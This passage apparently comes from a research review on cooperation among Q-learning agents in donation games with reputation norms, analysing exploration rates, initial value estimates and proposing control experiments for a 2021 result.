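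That result doesn't translate directly into an ideal rate for the 2021 learners, because Li and colleagues' agents chose based on their own last action, not a partner's label, and their reward could directly include reputation. But under stern judging, an agent with a bad label can also regain a good one by trying to help a good partner, so the same adjustment would be worth testing there.

More information doesn't always help either. Ku and colleagues varied the number of neighbours that each Q-learner observed and played against from 1 to 12. Cooperation on a grid peaked at three neighbours. Agents with one neighbour cooperated only when exploring. Those with 12 typically cooperated for a single round before defecting again, and changed action in 14% of rounds although they explored in only 1%. Ku and colleagues attribute this to information overload, since each neighbour adds another situation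 to learn about. But the number of opponents changed too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of information. Adding an agent's own label to the 2021 table would only double its size.

### Cooperation without reciprocity

Two Q-learners can cooperate for a long time even when their actions have no effect on how they are treated later. Geng and colleagues show how this happens in the one-shot donation game, where agents have no reputations and no memory of earlier moves. Mutual defection is the game's only true equilibrium, but the learners can also stay around a point where their estimated values for cooperating and defecting are equal, and cooperate most of the time.

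Defecting becomes unprofitable once the partner also switches to defection. Each agent's estimate for defection then falls quickly, while its estimate for cooperation stays high because it is rarely updated, so both agents return to cooperating. A learner that doesn't see its own label among fixed discriminators goes through a similar cycle, but in that case a bad label makes defecting unprofitable.

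This balance exists if the exploration rate ε satisfies

$$\varepsilon<1-\sqrt{\frac{c}{b}}$$

The limit on the exploration rate is about 0.55 at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 and 0.68 at a ratio of 10. Above the limit, agents update their estimates for cooperation and defection at similar rates, so the estimate for cooperation no longer stays high while they defect. The 2021 experiment used an exploration rate of 0.1, far below both limits. At that rate, Geng and colleagues' formula predicts that the two agents would prefer cooperation about 99% of the time at either ratio. They would cooperate about 94% of the time once exploratory moves are counted.

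Starting values determine whether the agents reach this state. We calculate from Geng and colleagues' equations that, with a discount factor of 0.99, two estimates that start nearly equal must both be above about 31 at a ratio of 5 and 56 at a ratio of 10. Lower estimates can also lead to this state, but only if both agents start out preferring cooperation. An agent that starts with zeros in its table and a slight preference for defection cannot reach it in either way.

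The analysis treats the agents as identical and their updates as smooth. Goll and colleagues simulated agents without this symmetry. In one simulation, two learners with a learning rate of 0.01 and initial cooperation probabilities of 90% and 70% seemed to settle on mutual cooperation. After about two million steps, cooperation collapsed, and the learners eventually fell into continuing cycles. Their initial value estimates were low, but higher for cooperation than for defection. When the estimates started at the highest possible level, these long cooperative periods didn't occur. Optimistic initial estimates therefore don't guarantee cooperation under every exploration method. The agents in these simulations chose more evenly between actions when the actions' estimated values were close.

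### Could this explain part of the 40%?

The 2021 learners had a low exploration rate, and nobody has reported their starting values, so some of the 40% cooperation at a ratio of 10 could have come from slow updating. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) reports a similar dependence on the benefit in games without reputations, where Q-learners without memory of past play cooperated in cycles, but only when joint cooperation was attractive enough. If the 2021 learners also cooperated in cycles, a measurement over the second half of a baseline run (200,000 encounters per agent) could easily have included cooperation that would later disappear.

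However, the two-agent calculation also predicts about 94% cooperation at a ratio of 5, where the 2021 learners hardly cooperated. This is likely because they played in a group of ten. When two identical agents both turn to defection, each immediately suffers from the other's change. In a group, an agent that starts defecting usually meets partners that are still cooperating, so its estimate for defection stays high. Chiva Gil's 500 learners also fell into mutual defection under the norm that labels everyone bad. Under image scoring at a ratio of 10, Smit and Santos's learners cooperated only 10% of the time, not far above the 5% that exploration alone produces. Slow updating therefore seems unlikely to contribute much, though a smaller contribution remains possible.

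The most useful control would repeat the 2021 run at a ratio of 10 with the same starting values but uninformative labels. Cooperation above 5% in that run could not depend on reputation. If the learners still cooperated about 30% of the time, most of the original 40% could be explained without reputation. If they cooperated only 5% of the time, nearly all of it would need an explanation based on reputation. Anastassacos and colleagues ran the norm that labels everyone bad, but their discussion compares it with stern judging only at a ratio of 5. Random labels would be a slightly closer control than that norm, because agents would still meet partners with both labels and divide their experience between the same table entries.

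A second check would be to start every agent with a preference for defection, as Geng and colleagues did. If cooperation then emerged under stern judging but not under random labels, that would show that the learners had learned the value of a good reputation.
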